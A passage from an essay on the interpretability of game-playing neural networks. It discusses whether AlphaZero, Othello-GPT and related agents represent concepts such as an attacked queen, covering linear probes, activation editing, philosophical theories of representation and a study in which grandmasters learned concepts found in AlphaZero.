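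The direction carries information about attacks on the queen only if an attack is more probable when the direction is active. Suppose that the queen is under attack in 10% of positions, and that the direction is active in 95% of those and in 2% of the others. It is then active in 9.5% + 1.8% = 11.3% of all positions, and when it is active, the probability of an attack is 9.5/11.3, or about 84%, up from 10%. The philosopher Fred Dretske required a probability of 1 under suitable background conditions. Most real detectors would not meet that standard outside a narrow range of circumstances.

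A successful probe shows that a layer contains certain information, but not that the network has worked that information out. The network's input contains the whole position, so any layer that preserves the input contains enough information to work out every attack, and a sufficiently powerful probe might do so itself. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss this problem for Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone, with no board and no rules. Li and colleagues' probes read the contents of the 64 squares from the network's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. In principle, the activations could have held just the list of moves, and the probes could have learned the rules. For the queen, researchers should therefore use a very simple probe and check that it does much worse on the raw input and on an untrained network.

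The best protection against this mistake is the demand, which goes back to Jerry Fodor, that a representation must help cause what the system does. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations so that the probe would report a different disc on a chosen square. The network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, even where this made them illegal in the actual game. In the chess example, researchers could take the position with the knight on c6 and remove the direction from the activations:

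z′ = z − (d · z) d

If the network uses the direction, its policy should now give less probability to queen moves and more to the kind of move it plays when the knight is on a6. Adding the direction in the a6 position should have the opposite effect. Changes of the same size in random directions would be the control, because any large change may disrupt a network's play.

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that a state can carry information and cause behaviour without representing anything. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round, but nobody needs to say that it represents the trigger. Ramsey asks anyone who calls a state a representation to explain what it does that an ordinary link in a causal chain does not. If the attacked-queen direction only causes queen moves, it looks very much like the firing pin.

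Fodor's further requirement, that a representation affect behaviour as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning, partly meets this challenge. In such reasoning, the effect of one belief depends on many others. A player who notices an attack on the queen will usually move it, but may capture the attacker instead, or ignore the attack because checkmate is available. Researchers could test this by adding the direction in many positions that call for different responses. If the network always moves its queen, the state works like a reflex. If it captures the attacker when it can and goes ahead with checkmate when one is available, the state contributes to something more like reasoning.

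For belief, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets standards of coherence and uniformity as well as accuracy and use. In chess, coherence would mean that the network does not represent the queen as safe while the attacked-queen direction is active. Uniformity would mean that the direction works the same way in openings and endgames, and for attacks by bishops and by pawns. The evidence from Othello-GPT is mixed. It handles boards that no legal game could produce, which suggests a general model of the board, but other researchers think it uses thousands of narrow rules to choose moves from the board. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that such rules may make its behaviour less psychological.

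Other theories compare representations to maps. A map is useful because the distances between towns on it correspond to distances on the ground. A chess network might have a different vector for an attack on the queen at each square. If these vectors mirrored the board, the change in the vector from d4 to e4 would match the change from d5 to e5. Researchers could measure this directly, though part of any match would come from the board-shaped layout that the programmers built in. A more telling test would be whether the vectors for attacks on a pawn, a rook and a queen are ordered by how much the player stands to lose.

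Structural similarity is easy to find, because very different sets of things can share the same pattern. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, therefore counts a correspondence as representational only if the system can exploit it in performing its task. To test this, researchers could replace the vector for an attack on d4 with the one for an attack on e4 and see whether the network's replies also shift by one square.

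The last condition concerns history. According to teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan did much to develop, a state's function determines what it represents, and the state has that function because some process selected it. Dretske's version applies to learning within a single lifetime. Grzankowski explains it in terms of an internal state, a feature of the surroundings and an action. For example, a creature might have a brain state that reliably occurs when fruit hangs overhead. Reaching up in that state brings food, so learning strengthens the link between the state and reaching. Once the state causes reaching because it indicates fruit, it represents fruit.

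In the network, S would be the active direction, F the attack and A the queen's retreat. Researchers could examine copies of the network saved at different stages of training to find out whether training linked the direction to the retreat because the direction indicates attacks. If so, the direction's influence on queen moves should grow as or after it comes to indicate attacks. Removing the direction should also raise the training loss, mainly in positions where the queen is under attack. Removing a by-product of training would not have this effect.

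### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

Smoke carries information about fire, and a rock lying in the sun carries information about the temperature. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains that information in this sense is always true, whereas a representation may be false. Unlike the rock, a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature, because its function is to show it.

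Harding, a philosopher who has proposed tests for representations in language models, requires the possibility of misrepresentation as well as information and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces this requirement to an idea Harding shares with Shea: representing something correctly should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresenting it should explain why it fails. Suppose a black pawn on d6 stands between White's queen on d4 and a black rook on d8, so the rook does not attack the queen. If the direction becomes active anyway and the network wastes a move saving the queen, we would like to explain the blunder by saying that the network misrepresented the queen as under attack.

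If a direction in the network's activations is active when the queen is under attack, but also when she is only in line with an enemy rook, the second case might seem to be an error. But the direction could instead mean "the queen is under attack or in line with an enemy rook", which would make the state accurate in both cases. Correlation alone can't decide between these readings, because the state correlates with whatever makes it active. A theory that looks only at correlation can therefore always remove an error by widening the meaning.

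A state's function can determine what it represents. During training, responding to real attacks helped the network predict good moves, while false alarms on blocked lines made its predictions worse. The state kept its influence because it responded to real attacks, so its function is to indicate attacks, and the alarm about the rook was an error. Biologists and philosophers have a similar dispute about toads, which snap at small dark moving things. They disagree about whether the toad's brain state is about flies, food or dark moving specks. Selection may favour one answer without excluding all the others. Likewise, if blocked lines hardly ever occurred in self-play, training would have done little to separate "attacked" from "attacked or lined up", and the meaning of the direction might be partly unsettled.

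More careful experiments can narrow down such questions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A probe that tested only for colour would have missed this simpler description.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that training can literally supply a function. Natural selection works on random mutations, while training adjusts weights to lower the loss, but both keep what works and so create a standard of normal and abnormal performance. Shea's theory gives a similar result. It attributes functions to outcomes that a system produces robustly in varied circumstances and that a process such as evolution or learning with feedback has stabilised. Good moves in many different positions seem to fit this description well.

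Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look outside the network for what fixes its meaning. In their story, a bank's network gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. When Lucie points to the number 13,483 in the middle of the network and asks what it means, the bank can only describe more arithmetic. To explain why the score is about credit risk, Cappelen and Dever draw on the network's causal history. It learned from millions of old credit decisions, and the same program trained on other data might have judged people's political leanings instead.

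Grzankowski argues that when a system recruits a state through learning, its use of the state does not depend on anyone having intended or interpreted it. A thermostat is different, because an engineer puts in the metal strip to register temperature. This distinction offers a reply to the objection that any function AlphaZero's states have is borrowed from people, like a thermostat's, because programmers chose the loss. Grzankowski's view seems right for the attacked-queen direction, which no programmer specified.

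If random numbers happened to produce a network with exactly the same weights as AlphaZero, it would play the same moves and give the same results in every experiment on its activations. But on a strictly historical theory its states would represent nothing, because it would have no training history. Some philosophers accept this, because nothing would explain why those states were there. Others take it as a reason to base meaning on what a system can do now. AlphaZero does have a training history, so the dispute affects the theory more than the conclusion about AlphaZero.

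Some papers do not include the capacity for error among their tests for representation. *Representation in large language models* omits it on the grounds that representing or misrepresenting something does not explain behaviour by itself, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* calls Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant for its purposes. Omitting the test is compatible with thinking that representations can be false. Anyone who credits the chess network with beliefs should accept that they can be false, since a belief that could not be false would be very odd.

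### Chalmers's proposal

To believe that its queen is under attack, a system must do more than represent the attack. Belief is a propositional attitude, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a state of having some attitude or opinion about a proposition, such as hoping, doubting or believing that something is the case. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to identify such attitudes from a system's internal workings. The project builds on David Lewis's question of what an imaginary man called Karl believes and desires, given all the physical facts about him. For a neural network, the starting point would be its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings. Nearly all of these are available, unlike the facts about Karl's brain.

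The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. His short example is about chess. The log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. In a log of the attacked-queen example, the judgement that the queen is under attack would appear after the knight move to c6 and disappear once the queen was safe. Chalmers suggests that researchers could keep a log finite by leaving out standing beliefs, such as that a queen is worth more than a knight, and recording only attitudes active at the time.

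Chalmers uses two kinds of principle that most theories share to decide what a state represents. Information principles concern the state's causes, and use principles concern its effects. Probes test the first kind and interventions test the second. Neither seems sufficient by itself, so the Othello result, which includes both, is stronger than a probing result alone would be.

Finding a concept in a network doesn't show that the network represents a proposition containing it. Directions for "queen" and "under attack" could both be active in a position where the queen is safe and a rook is in danger. To represent that the queen is under attack, the network has to connect the attack with the queen. Researchers could test this with pairs of positions that contain the same pieces, with the queen under attack in one and the rook in the other.

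Researchers would also have to identify the network's attitude to a proposition. The network could represent "the queen is under attack" as true now, as something that would be true after a possible move, or, if the queen is the opponent's, as a goal. Probes are much better at detecting belief-like states than goals, because researchers can use the rules of chess to check whether a queen is under attack but have no comparably simple way to check what the network's goals are. Probes also detect only what researchers think to look for. A complete log of the network's attitudes would have to include ones that nobody expected, and no current method can do that.

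Some philosophers will object that a network without consciousness or understanding can't have beliefs, whatever the log contains. Chalmers replies by defining generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat represents the current temperature and aims at another, so in this sense it has something like a belief and a goal. This definition lets researchers proceed without first settling what a mind is, but it is a much easier standard to meet. We could learn what AlphaZero represents from a log of generalised attitudes, but the log wouldn't show that any of it is mental. Chalmers also thinks there are several notions of belief, and that arguments about which is the real one are partly about words.

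Another objection is that the arithmetic already explains every move, so talk of attitudes adds nothing. Chalmers accepts that a computational explanation may predict behaviour better, but it could miss what different cases have in common. It would give two long calculations with different numbers for when the knight on c6 attacks the queen and when the pawn on c5 does. If the same state is active in both cases and leads the network to rescue its queen, then saying that the network represents the queen as under attack describes something the separate calculations leave out.

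## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to search AlphaZero's network for more than a hundred chess concepts. One of them, whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen, resembles the made-up attacked-queen example.

### How a linear probe works

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a concept and write a function c that computes it for any position. For the queen, c is 1 if the player to move can capture it and 0 if not. For king safety, the conventional engine Stockfish 8 already contains a suitable function, which gives a score on a continuous scale.
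2. Collect positions and label each one with its value of c. McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive and removed duplicate positions. They used 100,000 positions to train most probes and a further 30,000 to test them. For yes-or-no concepts they balanced the two answers, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for rare concepts.
3. Run the network on every position and record the activations z of one layer.
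4. Fit a predictor g(z) = w · z + b, where w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting minimises (g(z) − c)² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on only some of the layer's 16,384 activations. The network itself does not change.
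5. Score the probe on the test positions. For continuous concepts the score is r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts it is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that 50% counts as zero.

A probe's high score means little until we know how well the same kind of probe does on the raw board. For example, a linear probe can compute the difference in the number of pawns from the network's input by adding up the grid for one side's pawns and subtracting the grid for the other's, so success at layer 10 would show only that the network had preserved this information. But a rook can capture a queen only if the two stand on the same rank or file and every square between them is empty. A weighted sum of single squares handles such combinations of conditions badly. If the probe fails on the input and succeeds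 at layer 10, the layers in between have combined the information about individual squares.

The network's layers can make information about the position easier to extract, but they cannot add to it. McGrath and colleagues interpret a rise in r² as a measure of how much information becomes available to an observer using only linear methods.

They used two other baselines. One was the untrained network, because even random layers mix information from different squares, which might help a probe by accident. The other was a set of random labels, on which the probes scored zero everywhere.

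### What the probes found

McGrath and colleagues took their concepts from the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation and added 116 that they programmed themselves. They fitted a separate probe for each concept at each of the 20 layers, in copies of the network saved at many points during a million-step training run. They present the results in what–when–where plots, which show how well a probe predicts a concept at each layer and stage of training.

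In many of the plots, scores are low on the raw input and in the untrained network, and often stay low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise steeply through the early layers and level off, typically by layer 10. The later layers may be selecting a move or computing things not on the list of concepts.

Individual concepts depart from this pattern in informative ways:

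- **Total score.** The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation did best at layer 10 after a million steps, where McGrath and colleagues report an r² above 0.75.
- **Mate threat.** For the question of whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, accuracy kept rising throughout the network.
- **Threats.** AlphaZero's activations matched Stockfish's threat score more and more closely at first, then less closely as AlphaZero became stronger.
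- **Material.** After about 100,000 steps, this score became harder to predict from the later layers.
- **Imbalance.** Probes could recover this score, which rewards combinations of pieces such as a pair of bishops, from early layers but not from the last one.

The declines in probe score are also interesting, because a network that simply became better at computing everything in Stockfish's evaluation would not show them. AlphaZero may have first learned to compute something like Stockfish's idea of a threat and then replaced it with a better one, but a falling probe score alone cannot establish that.

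McGrath and colleagues also examined the total-score probe's most extreme errors and found 12 positions in which it rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's search continues until an exchange is over, so its evaluation does not need to account for the coming capture. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network therefore has to encode a little look-ahead. Twelve positions chosen for being extreme are weak evidence for this, but the mate-threat result also supports it.

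*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) complicates the explanation by studying Stockfish itself. It compares the small neural network that later versions of the engine use to evaluate positions with the older handwritten evaluation. The network often detected forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without any search. It has no policy output, so a network can learn to detect such tactics without also learning to choose moves.

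Pálsson and Björnsson also found that a weighted sum of the handwritten concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. The handwritten king-safety score was a particularly poor match for the network, which evaluated attacks on the king more realistically than the score did. The network seems to assess king safety in its own way, so a low probe score for "king safety" may mean only that it does not use the programmers' formula.

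### The order in which AlphaZero learned

Probes predict concepts from activations. To find out how concepts relate to the network's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues went in the other direction and predicted its value output v from a list of concepts c:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction within the value's range. In the simplest version, c contains only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights then work like the piece values that beginners learn, usually 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. By 128,000 training steps, AlphaZero's weights had moved close to these values.

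The second version used six of Stockfish's broader scores. The weights for material and space (room to manoeuvre) were the first to differ reliably from zero, after 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps, and did not increase much until 32,000. These results are averages over three training runs that started from different random weights, so the order does not depend on a single set of starting weights. McGrath and colleagues also repeated the what–when–where plots for a second run.

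Until about 25,000 training steps, the policy gave all first moves roughly equal probability. It then quickly came to favour 1. e4 and 1. d4. Black has 20 possible replies to 1. e4, and the policy's total probability for the four most common among human players rose from 20% to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The probe scores also rose sharply in this period, which is only a few percent of the whole run. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed the concepts before it could recognise good openings. The timing is consistent with this, but the two changes could also have a common cause, such as better training games.

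Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, judged games between saved versions of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps had only a crude grasp of material, while the one from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp. The later version won all 100 games between them. The 64,000-step version then won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one, which Kramnik attributed mainly to a better understanding of king safety. His comments are an expert's impressions, but the order they suggest, with material learned before king safety, matches the regression results.

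AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, while those in recorded human games became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, which is 4.32 bits when all 20 possible first moves are equally likely. AlphaZero's policy started there and fell to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Recorded human games from 1400 to 1800 opened with 1. e4 so often that their entropy was only 0.33 bits, and top-level play had reached 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human archive mostly preserves games by fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner.

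AlphaZero's opening preferences also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, Black's two main third moves are knight to f6 and pawn to a6, which many players now consider equally good. Of four training runs, two ended with a policy that gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred the pawn move. So even if the concepts emerge in a stable order, a finding about what AlphaZero prefers may hold only for one trained network.

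### Looking for concepts without a list

Because probes need a concept defined in advance, McGrath and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for recurring patterns in the activations without labels. ReLU leaves no negative activations, so they can form a matrix A with a row for each square of each position and a column for each of the 256 activations belonging to that square. The method approximates A as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

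A ≈ H · F

Each row of F is a factor, a group of activations that tend to occur together. The matrix H gives the strength of each factor on each square, so researchers can display a factor on a chessboard and try to work out what it responds to. McGrath and colleagues used 36 factors per layer and could interpret several in chess terms. Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained, and some may not correspond to any human concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* investigates this possibility.

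### From readable information to use

McGrath and colleagues state that concept-based methods like theirs establish "correlation and not causation". A probe shows what information an outside observer can extract from the activations, but not whether any later layer extracts it too.

Suppose the network computes which squares each rook can reach in order to assign probabilities to rook moves. A probe could then detect whether two rooks protect each other, even if nothing in the network depended on that fact. Imbalance may be a real example. Probes could recover it from early layers but not from the last, and its weight in predicting the value was close to zero.

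The value regression also does not prove that the network uses the other concepts. King safety could get a large weight because the network computes it, or because the network computes something else that usually accompanies a safe king. The test positions came from recorded games, where many good features tend to occur together.

McGrath and colleagues' sparse probes and raw-input baseline limit the other risk, that a probe computes the concept itself rather than reading it from the network. A control task also tests for this, by training the probe on a problem of similar difficulty that the network would not have learned to solve.

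Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used such a control on AlphaZero-style agents for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, here nine by nine, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. One basic concept is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by taking the other.

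Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each of nine concepts, some containing the pattern and others with its pieces scattered. As a control, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same fixed way. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their patterns have no meaning in Hex. If a probe could learn to recognise a bridge from any orderly encoding of the pieces, it would do equally well on both sets. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the shuffled ones. Selectivity was high for most patterns that could win the game at once and slightly lower when the same patterns were useful only in the long run. Two edge patterns scored low because the probe found them easily even on shuffled boards, so accuracy alone would have overstated how well the network represents them.

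The researchers also tested whether the agent used the concepts. For each concept, they built 100 positions in which the agent would win if it responded correctly to an attack on the pattern and lose otherwise. By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help a player connect. It began to pass these tests with search before it could pass them using the policy alone, and its test performance began to improve before probe accuracy did. This suggests that search found the right moves first and the network then learned the concepts from its training targets.

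The agent did less well with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. A good player never wastes a move on one, but the trained agent did so in 25% of the tests. It may not recognize dead cells, or it may recognize them but have no incentive to avoid them, since the training rewards winning and a wasted move in a won position doesn't reduce the reward.

These tests are stronger evidence than probing alone, but they do not show that the agent's representation of a pattern affects its move. Lovering and colleagues point out that every test for a connecting pattern could also count as a test of whether the agent interrupts an opponent who is about to win. They did not check whether the agent misplays a bridge on boards where its activations do not represent one. Showing this effect would require changing the representation and checking whether the move changes.

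### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made such a change in Othello-GPT, the network that predicts legal Othello moves. Unlike AlphaZero, it does not search or learn by self-play. In Othello, a move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Which moves are legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which the list of moves played does not give directly.

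The main version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on ordinary test games was 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* takes this as evidence against a lookup table of the kind Block imagined, because a table would have no entries for the missing games.

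Linear probes trained to tell whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. The 1.7% error mentioned earlier came from probes with one extra layer. That layer makes it more likely that the probe computes the square's state itself, but the same kind of probe had an error of about 26% on the untrained network, so most of the improvement must come from what Othello-GPT had learned.

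The editing experiment then used the probe as a guide. Let x be the activations at one layer, B′ the actual board with one disc changed, and L the probe's error if B′ were the right answer. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. Repeating this shifts the activations until the probe reports the changed disc. They had to edit the later layers as well, because these draw on information about earlier moves that the first edit does not touch, and can undo the change.

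If B′ had N legal moves, the researchers compared these with the network's N most probable moves and counted the mismatches in both directions. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On a second set of boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could hardly have memorised what to do on those boards. Changing the supposed representation thus altered the output in the way its content predicts. AlphaZero's concept probes did not provide this kind of evidence.

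The linear probes failed because their labels ignored whose turn it was. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". They could also change a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Similarly, when a concept seems absent from a layer of AlphaZero, the network may represent a closely related concept that the researchers had not defined.

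The Othello-GPT findings do not carry over directly to AlphaZero, however. AlphaZero receives the whole board as input, so finding a representation of the board in its early layers would be expected. The comparable experiment would be to edit the network's representation of a concept such as "the queen can be captured" and see whether the move changes. McGrath and colleagues did not do this, although Jenner and colleagues made related interventions in Leela's network using activation patching.

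### A world model or many local rules

Researchers still disagree about what the Othello results show. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a convincing example of a network with an internal model of an external state. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits it with a hidden model of the rules as well as the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven different language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout, with very similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work.

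The opposing view is that Othello-GPT relies on many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier research. One neuron (a single unit within a layer) responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule covers only a few squares and is far from a general understanding of how discs change colour.

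To find out how common such neurons are, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. The tree uses a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict how active the neuron will be. Trees with at most four questions in a row predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well (r² above 0.7). When the researchers replaced such neurons with the output of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well. When they deleted the neurons instead, its performance dropped sharply, so the network does use the rules that the trees describe to predict legal moves.

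A finer test turned off only the neurons whose rule matched one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original level in 34% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The difference supports the proposed rules, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have missed other mechanisms. They also cite Maar (2025) on circuits that update disc ownership across the whole board and do not follow local rules.

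This dispute arises partly because the term "world model" covers both the state of the board and the rules that govern it. Singh and colleagues agree that the network first computes the state of the board and then uses it to find legal moves, and their local rules describe how it does each of these. The evidence that the network represents the board is therefore strong, but the evidence that it models the rules is weaker. A person who understands Othello has a single rule that applies to every square and direction, while the network seems to have learned at least part of that rule case by case.

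The design of the network may explain some of this. A transformer cannot repeat the same layer as many times as needed, so storing many versions of a rule may be the practical way to apply it across the whole board at once. AlphaZero's convolutional layers use the same weights on every neighbourhood of squares, so there is less need for its network to learn a separate version for each square.

Othello-GPT seems to choose its moves by combining its internal board with quicker methods. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares became readable with the layer at which the predicted moves became correct. From about move 30 onwards, the moves often became correct at an earlier layer than the full board became readable, perhaps because most empty squares are legal late in the game and a shortcut is enough. Yet editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions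 almost as reliably as before, with an average of 0.112 errors. Even a probe that read the board perfectly in every position could not show how much the board and the quicker methods each contributed.

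## Where the network's concepts and human concepts differ

The probes in the last section could only find concepts that people had already defined. If AlphaZero's network formed its own concepts in self-play, it may have some that no chess player has named and lack others that every club player uses. Finding a useful concept unknown to people would be good evidence that researchers are not just reading human ideas into the activations. Finding that a human concept is missing or faulty could show that a state which matches it in ordinary games is something else.

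### Finding a concept that nobody has labelled

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack, including new ways of using old ideas. They assumed that the network stores each concept as a direction in a layer's activations. They had no labels to train a probe on, so they used evidence from AlphaZero's search.

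From any position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assume that this preference has a reason, namely that some concept is more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. They look for the simplest direction v that separates the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺(t) is the layer's vector of activations at step t of the chosen line, z⁻(t) is the corresponding vector for the rejected line, and T is 5 or 10. Minimising the L1 norm ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps v sparse, as the similar penalty did for the probes. Further constraints compare the chosen line with branches that the search rejected later. For a plan meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

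A vector of zeros satisfies these constraints as written, so a working version needs a margin between the two sides. Suppose a layer has only three activations, the margin is 1, and the chosen line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 0, −1) at the first step and (2, 1, 0) at the second. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the activation that was higher in the chosen line at both steps.

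The real layer has 16,384 activations, so some direction will nearly always satisfy a few constraints, often by coincidence. Most of the work is therefore discarding candidate directions. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because these positions probably involve something the network learned late in training.

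They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the stronger version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on prototypes, which are positions where v separates the chosen line from a rejected one, and learned to match the stronger version's move probabilities. Students trained this way matched the stronger version's choices on new prototypes far more often than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

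The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded activations for 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games, and computed a set of basis vectors for each, which are directions that can be combined to reproduce the recorded activations. A concept's novelty score is

‖v − v_H‖² − ‖v − v_A‖²

where v_H is the best approximation to v using k basis vectors from the human games, and v_A is the best approximation using k from AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%.

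"Novel" has a narrow meaning here, because the score compares positions from AlphaZero's games and human games as AlphaZero's network represents them. It does not measure what players know. At layer 19, the last before the policy and value calculations separate, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The raw inputs were about equally varied. Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain additional concepts. But the network trained on its own games, and it may simply have learned to make finer distinctions among the positions that occur in them.

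They also checked that directions found by this kind of optimisation can affect play. Using puzzles grouped by strategic theme, they found a direction for each theme and pushed the network's activations towards it. The policy then solved more of the puzzles on that theme, and the directions that had best fitted unseen examples helped most. This kind of intervention, called steering, gives better evidence than a probe can that the network uses a direction. But the themes were human ones, so the result supports the method more than any particular new concept.

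### The test with four grandmasters

Four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried to learn the concepts that remained. In the first phase, each player chose moves in puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main lines from its search. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

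| Player (anonymous) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. I calculated these counts from the paper's percentages and its totals of 36 or 48 puzzles per player over the three phases. All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16.

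The study with grandmasters had no control group. The puzzles in the third phase were different from those in the first, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as its tendency to give up material for space, and become better at guessing its moves on any concept. The experiment with student networks addressed this problem by training some students on random positions. A similar control for the grandmasters would have been to show some of them AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts.

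In one puzzle, White's pieces are active on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings usually shelter, and most players would continue there by capturing a pawn with the rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1. The plan is to bring the queen to c4 and regroup the other pieces on the queenside, because White cannot break through on the kingside. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The grandmaster who saw the puzzle chose the capture and thought it was the only way to equalise.

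Moving pieces to the other side of the board is a familiar idea in chess, but its use surprised the grandmaster in a position where White seemed committed to an attack. Schut and colleagues measured how another discovered concept related to familiar ones and found the strongest links with space and recapturing pieces. They conclude that the discovered concepts often combine known ideas in ways that break usual human principles. The evidence for knowledge that people lack is therefore mostly evidence of different judgements about when an idea applies. The evidence for ideas that people could not have described is much weaker.

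Matching moves can't show whether the grandmasters who improved acquired the same concept that AlphaZero has, since two players may choose the same move for different reasons. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in a first-phase puzzle but missed the quiet queen move that was part of the same plan, and then failed on a later puzzle for that concept. Scoring only the moves can also understate learning, because in the third phase players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else.

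The players' comments are more informative. In one position, AlphaZero plays a bishop to g5, where a black pawn attacks it, and then retreats it to e3, a square it could have reached at once. A grandmaster had played the bishop straight to e3. After seeing the analysis, the player explained that the pawn's advance weakens Black's position and gives White a target to attack later. The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept in the first phase and two of four in the third. Someone who can explain a move and find similar moves in new positions has learned something real, though perhaps only part of what the direction in AlphaZero's network captures.

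Another comment concerns a concept AlphaZero lacks. In an endgame that should be drawn, AlphaZero offered a pawn exchange that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster called this the worst of the drawing moves in practice, because Black could have played on without risk and waited for White to make a mistake. "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play", the grandmaster said. AlphaZero's training does little to encourage such a concept, since its opponent is always as strong as itself.

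### How a weak program beats KataGo

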